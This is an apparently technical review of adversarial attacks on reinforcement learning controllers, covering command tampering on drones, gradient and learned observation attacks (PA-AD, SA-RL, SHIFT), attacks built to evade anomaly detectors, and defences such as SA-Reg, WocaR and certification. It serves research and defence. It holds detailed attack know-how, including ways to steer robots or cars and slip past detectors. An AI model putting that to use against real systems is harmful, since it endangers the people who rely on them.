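Robust training prepares a policy for altered commands but does not stop them. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) adds a guard to a drone controller. The attacker exploits a memory flaw to overwrite commands after the policy has computed them, so checks on the policy's inputs do not detect the attack.

The guard is a small neural network between the policy and the motors. At every step, it receives the possibly altered command, a compressed summary of the drone's recent movements and a prediction of the drone's next state. It then outputs the command to execute, without first detecting whether there is an attack.

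Training has two phases. In simulation, a "teacher" version is given facts about the attack, such as its size and duration, and learns to recover the original command. A "student" version then learns to imitate the teacher from the drone's last 80 recorded states and its own past actions, the only information it will have in flight.

The tests used one simulated quadcopter, and the attacker added an error to one or all of its four commands. ARMOR, the main comparison, is a controller designed to withstand false sensor readings. Each cell shows the percentage of missions that succeeded, followed by the percentage that ended in a crash. The remaining missions neither succeeded nor crashed.

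| Altered command | Ordinary controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18 / 69 | 25 / 57 | 95 / 0 |
| Roll | 19 / 80 | 23 / 75 | 94 / 0 |
| Thrust | 61 / 3 | 68 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64 / 35 | 85 / 14 | 94 / 0 |
| All four | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 67 / 10 |

The guard was less reliable against attacks it hadn't trained on. After training only on altered pitch commands, it completed 77% of missions on average when the attacker altered one of the other three. After training only on gain, it completed 44% of missions when the attacker altered pitch.

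Salehi and Pattabiraman also tested a roll error that grew gradually, which they call stealthy. ASGARD completed every mission under this attack, compared with 94% under ordinary roll errors, so the gradual attack doesn't seem to have been a harder test. None of the attackers adjusted the errors to exploit the guard's mistakes. The researchers trained ARMOR under action attacks too, but they didn't compare ASGARD with a training method designed for those attacks, such as worst-shift training. The results therefore show that a runtime guard can help, but not that it works better than those methods.

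The evidence on performance without attacks comes from training curves, in which ASGARD and the ordinary controller reached about the same reward. Since ASGARD rewrites commands all the time, a buyer would also want to know how often it spoils a mission when nobody is attacking.

The protection also depends on where the attacker can alter commands. The threat model assumes that the policy and the guard are in read-only memory and that only the commands are exposed. An attacker who can overwrite the guard's output, or reach the wires to the motors, bypasses the guard. Under the same assumptions, a simpler defence might work equally well. The controller could attach a cryptographic code to each command for the motor unit to verify, or a second copy of the policy next to the motors could recompute the command and reject any mismatch. Unlike a learned guard, these checks wouldn't have to estimate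 the original command, but they would need protected keys or trustworthy inputs.

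## Finding the observation changes that mislead a trained policy

An attacker who can't change an agent's actions directly can still influence them by changing its observations. The attacker can only cause actions that the policy would take for some observation within the perturbation limit ε. If the policy is a neural network, the attacker can use its gradient to find these observations quickly.

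### Following the gradient

Suppose a robot observes two features, x₁ and x₂, and steers right if the score

g = 2x₁ − 3x₂

is positive, and left otherwise. When the features are 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.1 and the robot steers right. The gradient of the score is (2, −3), so lowering x₁ or raising x₂ lowers the score. If the attacker changes both by ε in these directions, the score falls by 5ε, so any ε above 0.02 is enough to change the action. With ε = 0.03, the robot sees 0.47 and 0.33, the score is −0.05, and it steers left. If the attacker raised both features by 0.03 instead, the score would still be 0.07.

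Choosing the right direction for each change matters much more when a policy has many inputs. Suppose a policy's score depends on 28,224 brightness values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 0.001 in the worst direction shifts the score by 0.28. Changes of the same size in random directions typically shift it by about 0.0017, because they mostly cancel out.

A neural network isn't linear, but the fast gradient sign method treats it as linear close to the current input x:

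x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Here x̃ is the false observation and J is a loss that rises as the policy becomes less likely to choose its preferred action. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so this loss would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore converts the Q-values into probabilities when computing the attack.

In 2017, Huang and colleagues tested the method on trained agents in four Atari games, using three learning algorithms. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes of at most 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. DQN agents tended to be the most vulnerable. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so rounding would erase changes this small. An attacker would have to make them inside the agent's software, after the image has been converted.

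The researchers also let the attacker concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. An average change of 0.001 across 28,224 values is enough to turn about 28 of them from black to white. Concentrating the change this way did the most damage for a given total. In one Pong frame, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one.

### Attacks without the victim's network

Calculating the victim network's gradient requires its weights. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained a substitute agent on the same game and used the substitute's gradient instead. This attack was weaker, especially when the substitute had used a different learning algorithm, but it still significantly reduced the victim's performance in most games. The attacker needs access to the training environment but doesn't have to query the victim.

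An attacker who can query the victim can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each input and comparing the outputs. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that this suits products shipped to customers or offered as an online service. It takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for one Atari decision, which is too slow to do during a game. A faster version samples some pixels, then concentrates on the neighbours of the most important ones. Another computes changes for a few important frames and reuses them on similar frames, which is fast enough for real time. They also misled a toy robot with a printed patch, which shows that an attacker doesn't always need access to the software.

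*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes even less. The attacker has only recordings of the task being done safely, which needn't come from the victim. The attacker uses them to build a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints, then uses both to choose each change to the observations. The attacker must still be able to read and alter the victim's observations at every step.

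### Choosing the moment and the destination

A false observation does little harm in Pong while the ball is far from the paddle. Lin and colleagues therefore attack only when the victim has a strong preference, which they measure as

c(s) = (probability of the most likely action) − (probability of the least likely action)

Let c be the probability of the victim's most preferred action minus that of its least preferred action. If three actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, c is 0.88, and if all three are equally likely, c is 0. The attacker sets a threshold and, whenever c reaches it, looks for a small change to the observation that makes the victim take its least preferred action.

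In five Atari games, this timed attack reduced the return as much as attacking every step did, while altering an average of 25% of steps. The researchers reached that figure by trying different thresholds, so a real attacker would also need a chance to tune the threshold. The rule also assumes that a policy's confidence shows how much a step matters, but a policy can be very sure of a choice that barely affects its return.

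Lin and colleagues also tried to lure agents to a chosen state. The attacker trains a network on game video to predict the screens that would follow a sequence of actions. The attacker then samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and samples new sequences similar to those. After several rounds, it picks the best sequence and alters the current observation so that the victim takes the first action in that sequence. It then plans again from wherever the victim ends up, in case the victim did something else.

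The success rate of over 70% given in the abstract applies only to three of the five games, and to targets less than about 40 steps away. Luring worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate. An attack counted as successful if the final screen was close enough to the target screen, which isn't quite the same as reaching a particular dangerous situation. The video model needs no information about the victim, but the attacker uses the victim's network to find the observation changes.

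### Why the most harmful action now may not be the best attack

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can take the main path, take a side path beside a drop, or stop, with Q-values of 10, 8 and 2. An attacker who considers only the current step makes it stop, which lowers its expected return from 10 to 2. But the side path's value of 8 holds only if the robot sees correctly from then on. If one more false reading there would send it over the edge, for a return of −50, the attacker does far more harm by choosing the side path, despite its higher Q-value.

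To find the strongest attack, the attacker has to take its own later interventions into account. Zhang, Chen and colleagues model this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, plus a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show in each state s. The attacker picks an observation ŝ from B(s) and the victim acts on it, but the environment continues from the true state s. For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of each state satisfies

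V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) × [expected reward + γ × expected V(s′)]

where the expectations are for action a in the true state s. Starting from any values and applying this equation repeatedly leads to the right ones.

In the corridor with the charger in cell 3, the clean returns from cells 1 and 2 are 0.8 and 1. If the attacker can misreport the position by one cell, nothing changes, because the robot goes right whether it sees cell 1 or cell 2. If the limit is two cells, the attacker can report cell 4 when the robot is in cell 2, as in the earlier attack. The robot then goes left, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62 in the first round of the calculation. That lowers the value of cell 1 to 0.458, which lowers the value of cell 2 again, and both eventually settle at −1, the value of never reaching the charger. The attack is harmless at a limit of one cell and completely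 successful at two, so testing only one limit can be very misleading.

Agents that don't use neural networks can also have this weakness. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the strongest attack on an agent that used an exact table in a small grid. The attacker reported a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, which made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. A smoother network would therefore not be enough to protect every agent.

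### Training the attacker by reinforcement learning

When there are too many states for an exact calculation, the attacker can learn by trial and error. In the 2021 method, usually called SA-RL, a neural network takes the true state as input and outputs a change to the observation, which the algorithm trims to the limit ε. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the attacker receives the victim's reward with its sign reversed. Over many episodes, the attacker learns which changes do the most harm in the long run. It needs no access to the victim's network, but it has to run the victim many times and see the true states and rewards.

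The attacker has to learn to set every number in the observation at each step, which for an Atari agent means 28,224 numbers. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the problem in two. In their attack, PA-AD, a "director" learns which action to steer the victim towards, and an "actor" uses the victim's gradient to look for an observation within the limit that produces that action. In Atari, the director has at most 18 actions to choose from. At the junction above, it could learn to choose the side path without learning how to draw the misleading image. If the actor can't produce the chosen action, the director still learns from the resulting reward.

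If the victim chooses actions at random from a distribution, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as it can. For continuous commands, the actor looks for the observation that brings the victim's command closest to the director's target. The best director provably gives the strongest possible attack if the actor solves its own problem exactly. When neural networks are used, both the director and the actor are only approximate.

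The table shows average returns from their experiments. The Atari victims are DQN agents and the robots use PPO. "Best single-step attack" means the most damaging of the tested methods that choose each change separately.

| Task | Limit ε | No attack | Random noise | Best single-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
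| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD did the most damage on every task except HalfCheetah, although its lead on Seaquest was far too small to mean much. Its lead was largest on Ant, which has 111 sensor readings, while the other robots have 11 to 17. This fits the explanation that SA-RL struggles with large observations.

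SA-RL barely affected the Atari agents. It had the same number of training steps as PA-AD and didn't converge, so its failure says little about the victims. A tester who used only SA-RL would have concluded that the Pong agent was robust, when a different attack with the same limit made it lose every point. (The limit for Pong is about a twentieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so this attack too would have to happen inside the software.)

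PA-AD needs the victim's network, whereas SA-RL doesn't. A developer testing their own agent has the network anyway, and can run both.

### Imposing a chosen behaviour

An attacker may want to control what the victim does on the way to its goal, rather than lower its return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that an attacker steers past a particular shop, or slows at one crossing to cause congestion. The car may still arrive safely and earn nearly its usual reward. The luring attack, by contrast, only needs the victim to end up in a certain state.

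The obvious method is to alter each observation to bring the victim's next action as close as possible to the target policy's. Like other single-step attacks, this method doesn't plan ahead. If no permitted observation produces the target policy's action in the current state, the attacker should steer the victim to a state where one does.

Yamabe and colleagues instead train an attacker by imitation, using a few recorded demonstrations of the behaviour the attack should produce in the victim. A second network, the discriminator, learns to output a number D near 1 for the attacked victim's behaviour and near 0 for the demonstrations. The attacker's reward is −log D, which is 0.1 when D is 0.9 and 2.3 when D is 0.1, so it learns to make the victim behave as in the demonstrations. As in SA-RL, the victim is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's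 network.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm. Each victim had learned one task, such as opening a window, and the attacker tried to make it do the opposite. Changes to the standardised sensor readings were limited to 0.3. The table compares the reward the victim earned on the attacker's task with the reward of a policy trained for that task. The single-step attack uses the victim's network and the target policy. SA-RL and PA-AD use a reward function for the attacker's task, and the imitation attack uses 20 demonstrations.

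| Attacker's task | Policy trained for it | Random noise | Single-step | SA-RL | PA-AD | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,505 | 4,255 | 3,962 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 506 | 493 | 566 |
| Open tap | 4,544 | 1,372 | 2,541 | 1,448 | 1,420 | 3,031 |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,421 | 3,295 | 3,336 |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 589 | 640 | 1,937 | 763 | 2,043 |

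An attacker could make a robot trained to open a window close it almost perfectly, but had little success making a window-closing robot open one. Yamabe and colleagues explain that in the difficult cases, the victim and the target policy visit very different states and take very different actions. There may be no observation close to the current one that would make the victim behave roughly as the attacker wants. An assessor therefore can't infer from one failed attack that attacks aimed at other behaviours would also fail.

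The imitation attack's main advantage is that it needs less information than the others, though it isn't consistently stronger. Four demonstrations worked nearly as well as 20. In a version the researchers call "no-box", the attacker doesn't see the victim's actions, and the results were almost the same. They attribute this to the simulator, where each action has a predictable effect, so the attacker can infer the action from the victim's movement. The name is slightly misleading, because the attacker still has to feed the victim false observations over many training episodes and watch what happens.

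*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier attack of this kind, which learns the desired behaviour from human preferences. This is useful when a person can recognise the behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a reward for it. But according to Yamabe and colleagues, the attack requires access to the victim's network and three separate training procedures.

### Changing what an image means

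Most of these attacks keep every number in the observation close to its true value. In a driving simulator, changing each pixel by up to 15 on a scale of 255 produces visible noise but leaves the pedestrians on the crossing where they are, so a defence that removes the noise can recover the scene. The attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead generates a clean-looking image of a different scene.

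The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. The attacker trains it on ordinary runs to predict the next frame from the last few frames and actions. During the attack, the attacker uses the victim's Q-values to steer each step towards an image s̃ for which Q(s, π(s̃)) is low, so the action the victim takes after seeing s̃ is bad in the true state s. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal frames, corrects the image if it starts to look unnatural.

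One version, SHIFT-O, bases each image on the true history. In the driving example, it removes the pedestrians and leaves the rest of the street unchanged. The other version, SHIFT-I, bases each image on the false frames the victim has seen so far, so together the frames can show a consistent journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

The table shows results in the Atari game Freeway against DP-DQN, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean up observations. An undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack.

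| Attack on every frame | Return | Steps with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step gradient, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

PA-AD had strong results against undefended agents, but here it did no more damage than the simple gradient attack. SHIFT-O did more damage than rotation while changing fewer actions, again showing that the damage depends on which actions an attacker changes.

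The researchers conclude that SHIFT breaks all known defences, but this depends on how often it attacks. When SHIFT-O altered only a quarter of the frames, an agent with another diffusion-based defence, DMBP, still scored 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in the shooting game Doom. The undefended agent scores 75.4 in Doom without an attack. SHIFT-I remained very damaging at the same nominal rate, but the rates aren't comparable because SHIFT-I still shows the victim generated frames between attacks to maintain the illusion, without steering them towards bad actions.

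The evidence that SHIFT is hard to notice is also mixed. Its images had the lowest reconstruction errors in the comparison, but the attack uses the same kind of autoencoder to reduce that error, so a different detector would be a fairer test. Sun, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no current attack can change an image's meaning while also fitting the history and staying close to the true scene. SHIFT-O makes pedestrians vanish between frames, and SHIFT-I shows an imagined journey that a single real frame can expose.

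SHIFT also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's policy, its Q-values and every defence in use, and sees the true state at each step. The researchers call the attack "policy-agnostic" because the diffusion model works against different victims without retraining, but the attacker still needs each victim's policy and Q-values to steer the images.

### Passing statistical tests

An image can look perfectly natural and still appear too often. In the example with starting states A and B, an attacker who always misreports the state makes A appear in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third. The best test for this adds up, over all episodes, the logarithm of

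(probability of the observation under attack) / (probability without an attack)

Each report of A adds ln 2 = 0.69 and each report of B subtracts 0.69, so under attack the total rises by an average of 0.23 per episode. After 20 episodes, the observations are typically about 100 times as likely under attack as without one.

Franzmeyer and colleagues let the attacker choose how much of this evidence to leave. The attacker sets a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and trains to minimise the victim's return, with a penalty whose weight rises when the divergence is above the limit and falls when it is below. In the example, the attacker could always misreport A and misreport B three-quarters of the time. The victim's return would be 1/12, half its return under the undetectable attack, and the victim would need about 78 episodes instead of 20 to gather the same evidence. This may be a worthwhile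 trade for an attacker that needs only ten episodes.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found that, in larger simulated tasks, these attacks still worked against victims with leading anomaly detectors, which caught earlier kinds of attack. In a small study, people also found these attacks harder to spot. The attacker must be able to sample both the environment and the victim's policy, and the method doesn't scale to camera images, according to Sun, Liu and colleagues. *CIVA* adapts the method to images by penalising the difference between each altered frame and a prediction of the clean one. This keeps single frames plausible but doesn't ensure that the whole sequence has the right statistics.

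An attacker that completely replaces the sensor readings needs a good model of the system. Rani and Franceschetti assume the attacker first eavesdrops without interfering and can't choose the agent's actions during that time. If the agent rarely visits some states, the attacker learns little about them, and its invented readings there are more likely to be detected.

The guarantee against detection covers only what the victim observes. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim receives no reward signal once it is deployed. In the two-state example, a victim that received genuine rewards would see its average reward fall from 1 to 1/6, even though its observations looked completely normal.

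## Training and certifying policies against altered observations

False observations do harm only by changing the policy's actions, so a defender can train the policy to act almost the same way on every observation within the perturbation limit ε of the true one. The defender can also let an attacker alter observations during training, so that the policy learns to avoid states where a false reading would be dangerous. Guaranteeing a minimum return requires a certificate, which neither approach provides.

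### Four ways to train

SA-Reg, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over visited states of [ max over s̃ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)) ]

Here s̃ is a false observation, and D measures how much the action probabilities change. D can be the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If a car brakes with probability 0.9 in the true state and the attacker can lower this to 0.6, D is 0.3. The weight λ sets how strongly training favors consistency over reward.

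SA-Reg penalises a switch between two equally good actions as heavily as a switch to a disastrous one. RADIAL (2021) concentrates on harmful changes, which it identifies using the advantage A(s, a), or how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. It computes the ordinary loss as if the attacker had made every better-than-average action as unlikely as ε allows, and every worse-than-average action as likely as ε allows.

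WocaR (2022) also accounts for later steps by training a second value network, which assumes that a false observation causes the worst action it could at every future step. The worst-shift training of Nie and colleagues uses a similar network for action attacks. The policy in WocaR then learns to favour actions with a high worst-case value. No attacker is needed during training.

Alternating adversarial training repeats two stages. The defender first freezes the policy and trains an SA-RL or PA-AD attacker against it, then freezes the attacker and trains the policy on the altered observations. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer but wide. In fog, the wide bridge may be the better choice. Falling off the narrow bridge under attack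 gives the policy a reason to take the wide one, which a penalty on inconsistent actions does not.

The drawback is that training takes twice as many steps, because the attacker and the policy each need their own experience. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by proving that the attacker's value function is the negative of the agent's value function under attack. The learner can therefore compute the attack from the agent's value estimates and reuse stored experience.

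### How the penalties are related

In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound for each of the three penalties on the return an attacker can take away. The bound for SA-Reg is

clean return − worst-case return ≤ [ 2 R_max / (1 − γ)² ] × D̄

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value and D̄ is the average policy change the attacker causes, measured over the states the policy visits without an attack.

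With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in brackets is 20,000, so an average policy change of 0.01 allows a loss of 200. Returns in this environment lie between −100 and 100, so a loss of 200 spans the whole range and the bound guarantees nothing. The average change would have to be at most 0.001 for the bound to limit the loss to 20. The bound is a reason to penalise policy changes, but a defender can't use it to estimate how much return a trained policy might lose.

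The formula includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that the original SA-Reg paper mistakenly left out of one term. The correction matters little here because the uncorrected factor was already 19,802.

For RADIAL, the bound has two parts:

loss of return ≤ −[ 1/(1 − γ) ] × (average advantage of the actions taken under attack) + [ 2γ A_max / (1 − γ)² ] × D̄

A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value. The first part is RADIAL's objective and the second is SA-Reg's penalty, which helps explain why the two work well together.

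The bound for WocaR similarly has two parts. The first, the worst-case advantage, equals the negative of the loss of return, and the second has twice SA-Reg's factor. Moving the first part to the other side and halving both sides gives the SA-Reg bound again, so this theorem adds no independent reason to combine the two methods.

Andam and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots with PPO, using two million steps each, and tested every policy against 2,328 learned attackers. The table lists each policy's clean return, then its return under the most damaging attacker. The rows for alternating training and Advis come from a companion paper with the same set-up, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026). Training a policy with ordinary PPO takes 1.2 hours.

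| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 | 2.2 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 | 2.4 |
| WocaR, without SA-Reg | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 | 2.5 |
| Alternating, SA-RL attacker | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 | 2.5 |
| Alternating, PA-AD attacker | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 | 4.6 |
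| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 | 2.5 |
| WocaR + SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 | 2.8 |
| SA-Reg, automatic weight | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 | 2.5 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg, automatic weight | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 | 3.0 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 | 1.7 |

Adding SA-Reg improved the return under attack of both RADIAL and WocaR on every robot, and on Walker2d it turned policies that collapsed under attack into usable ones. The original WocaR already includes a form of this penalty, so the row without it tests one component of the method. On Hopper, even the most robust policy loses 40% of its clean return under attack.

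### Setting the weight automatically

Developers usually find λ by training many policies with different values. Andam and colleagues instead let the developer choose a tolerance η, the share of the clean return that an attacker may take away, and adjust λ after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + ν × (estimated loss − η × clean return))

where ν is a step size. If the clean return is 100, η is 0.2 and the estimated loss is 30, the loss is 10 over the tolerance and λ goes up. If the estimate falls below 20, λ goes down and the policy can pursue reward more freely.

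The estimated loss comes from the bounds above, so it can be far too high. The researchers therefore rescale the gradients so that the penalty doesn't swamp the reward. They also use the largest reward seen in recent runs instead of the true maximum, and they drop a term for how much the policy changes between updates. These adjustments made training stable, but the tolerance is no longer a guarantee. The SA-Reg version on Walker2d had a tolerance of 10% and lost 33% under attack. On Hopper it had a tolerance of 20% and lost 53%. (The tolerance applies to the discounted return and the tests measured total reward, but discounting is unlikely to explain gaps this large.)

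The developer still has to tune the tolerance. For the RADIAL version on HalfCheetah, reducing the tolerance from 20% to 10% cut the return under one family of attacks from 4,680 to 888. A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results across the three robots.

### Estimating the attacked return from ordinary runs

Adversarial importance sampling, or Advis, tries to account for long-term harm without a second network or any attacked episodes. It reweights ordinary episodes according to how likely they would be under attack:

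1. Run the current policy without an attacker and record the episodes.
2. For each recorded state, compute bounds on the policy's output over all observations within ε.
3. Give each recorded action its worst-case probability, as RADIAL does: the lowest possible if the action was better than average, and the highest possible if it was worse.
4. Divide that by the action's original probability, and multiply these ratios along the episode to get its weight, w.
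5. Estimate the attacked return as the average of w × return, and add a loss that rewards a high estimate or penalises a gap between it and the clean return.

Suppose an episode consists of good actions that each had a probability of 0.8, and an attacker could lower each to 0.6. The ratio at each step is 0.75, so the episode's weight is 0.56 after two steps and less than one in a million after 50, when the episode has practically no influence. Other episodes can get very large weights, so the estimate may depend on a few of them.

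Andam and colleagues reduce this problem by using short stretches of each episode and raising ε gradually during training. They also divide the total of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. If two episodes have weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and returns of 10 and 2, dividing by the number of episodes gives 0.8, which is lower than either return, while dividing by the sum of the weights gives 4. This change introduces some bias but makes the estimate much steadier, and the versions that used it were generally more robust.

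The result still only approximates a real attack, because an attacker can show the policy just one false observation at each time step, whereas step 3 may assume a different one for each action the policy could take.

Using batches similar in size to those of the other methods, Advis took 1.67 hours to train, about 40% longer than ordinary PPO. Most of the extra time went into computing the output bounds. The paper also reports a training time of 0.87 hours, less than PPO's, but that run used larger batches and five parallel environments instead of two.

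Andam and colleagues conclude that Advis is the most robust method, but they compared it with other methods used on their own. WocaR combined with SA-Reg did better than Advis on HalfCheetah and had more than twice its return under attack on Walker2d, though it took longer to train. Advis has a clear advantage only on Hopper.

### Caution when choosing actions

An agent can also be cautious at the moment it acts. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, a 2024 method by Sun and Zheng, keeps a set M of the states the agent could be in. At each step, the agent removes the states that are too far from the observation to have produced it. It then chooses

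arg max over a of [ min over m in M of Q(m, a) ]

which is the action with the best worst case, and updates M to the states this action could lead to.

In the corridor with the charger in cell 3, an attacker can misreport the position by up to two cells. If the robot sees cell 4 and remembers nothing, it could be in cell 2, 4 or 5. Across these cells, the lowest Q-value is 0.62 for both left and right, so the rule produces a tie. A robot that remembers moving right from cell 1 can rule out cells 4 and 5, as before, and moves right to reach the charger.

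The original method uses the worst case both to choose actions and to learn its Q-values. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two uses. They trained one Q-table with worst-case targets and another with ordinary targets, both on attacked observations, and tested each with the cautious rule and the usual greedy rule. The table shows average returns over 500 training runs on a 5 × 5 grid. The last column uses each run's lowest return across tests against 21 attackers and one test without an attacker.

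| Q-table | Rule for choosing actions | Clean return | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Worst-case targets | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Worst-case targets | Cautious | −687 | −744 |
| Ordinary targets, attacked data | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary targets, attacked data | Cautious | −732 | −848 |

Switching to the cautious rule improved the lowest return in 90% of runs with the first attacked table and 76% with the second. Among agents that already used the cautious rule, worst-case targets gave better results in 65% of runs. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the agent chose actions, and training on attacked data alone helped very little.

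The cautious agent is not suitable for deployment on this grid, though. Even without an attacker, it typically couldn't narrow its position down to fewer than three or four cells, and about 70% of its episodes ran until the 1,000-step limit. In more than half of the runs with worst-case targets, the lowest return came from the test with no attacker.

The rule did much better where ε was small compared with the environment. In a continuous version of the grid, it raised the return under a search attack from −15.4 to 0.8 with worst-case targets and from −17.0 to 1.9 with ordinary ones. Clean returns fell only from 4.4 to 2.9 with worst-case targets and from 4.6 to 4.4 with ordinary ones. On the pole-balancing task, adding the rule to an ordinary network without retraining it raised the return under random sensor errors from 291 to the maximum of 500. Each result comes from only five training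 runs.

To add the rule to an existing agent, a defender needs the limit ε and a model of how the environment moves. In these two tests, the researchers used the true equations of motion. The protection can also fail suddenly when ε is larger than expected. In a small pole-balancing test with attacks on the pole's sensors, the return fell from 500 at ε = 0.05 to 140 at ε = 0.10.

The cautious rule made decisions 6.8 times slower on the grid, 2.3 times slower on its continuous version and 34 times slower in pole balancing, though the slowest still took only 1.14 milliseconds. The method could require too much computation for larger problems. In pole balancing, the agent checked two values for each of four sensor readings, or 16 combinations. The same search for a robot with 17 readings would check 131,072 combinations.

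### Clean return against worst-case return

Robust training often makes a policy perform worse when nobody attacks. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with training that directly maximises the return under the strongest attacker. Each cell shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six types of attack.

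| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Change in clean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | −32% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | −55% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | −72% |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | −68% |

In theory, this sacrifice may be unnecessary. If no permitted false observation changes which action is best, a single policy achieves both the highest clean return and the highest worst-case return. Li, Lv and colleagues argue that training fails to find this policy because gradient methods stop wherever small changes no longer help, and a strong attacker creates many such points. For example, a robot that starts to run faster may at first be easier to trip. Training then returns it to a slow shuffle, even if a fast, stable gait exists.

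One of their results fits this explanation well. The Hopper policy from worst-case training earned 3,156 under one of the weaker attacks, about 50% more than without an attack. A policy that does better with false observations than with true ones is clearly not the best available. Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training so that the policy can get past these traps. It consistently achieved higher returns than direct worst-case training, both with and without attacks.

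However, the conflict is real when the theory's condition fails. In the corridor example above, the same reading can come from cell 2 or cell 4, where the robot must move in opposite directions. No training method can resolve this ambiguity for a policy without memory. A defender who sees clean return fall should therefore check whether states that need different actions can produce the same observation. If they can, better sensors or added memory will help more than a better training method.

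### Certifying each action

The simplest certificates come from bounds on the network's output. Each input can range from x − ε to x + ε, and these ranges determine the range of every neuron, computed layer by layer. The earlier steering policy turns right when the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ is positive. At (0.5, 0.3) with ε = 0.01, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.31 = 0.05, so no permitted attack can change the action. The certificate holds until ε reaches 0.02, where the earlier attack starts to work.

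In a deeper network, the certified range is often smaller than the true one. Suppose two neurons both equal x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but a calculation that treats the neurons separately puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. More elaborate methods track such relationships and give tighter bounds. The extra computation is moderate; in the robot experiments above, computing bounds took 0.6 of SA-Reg's 2.2 training hours.

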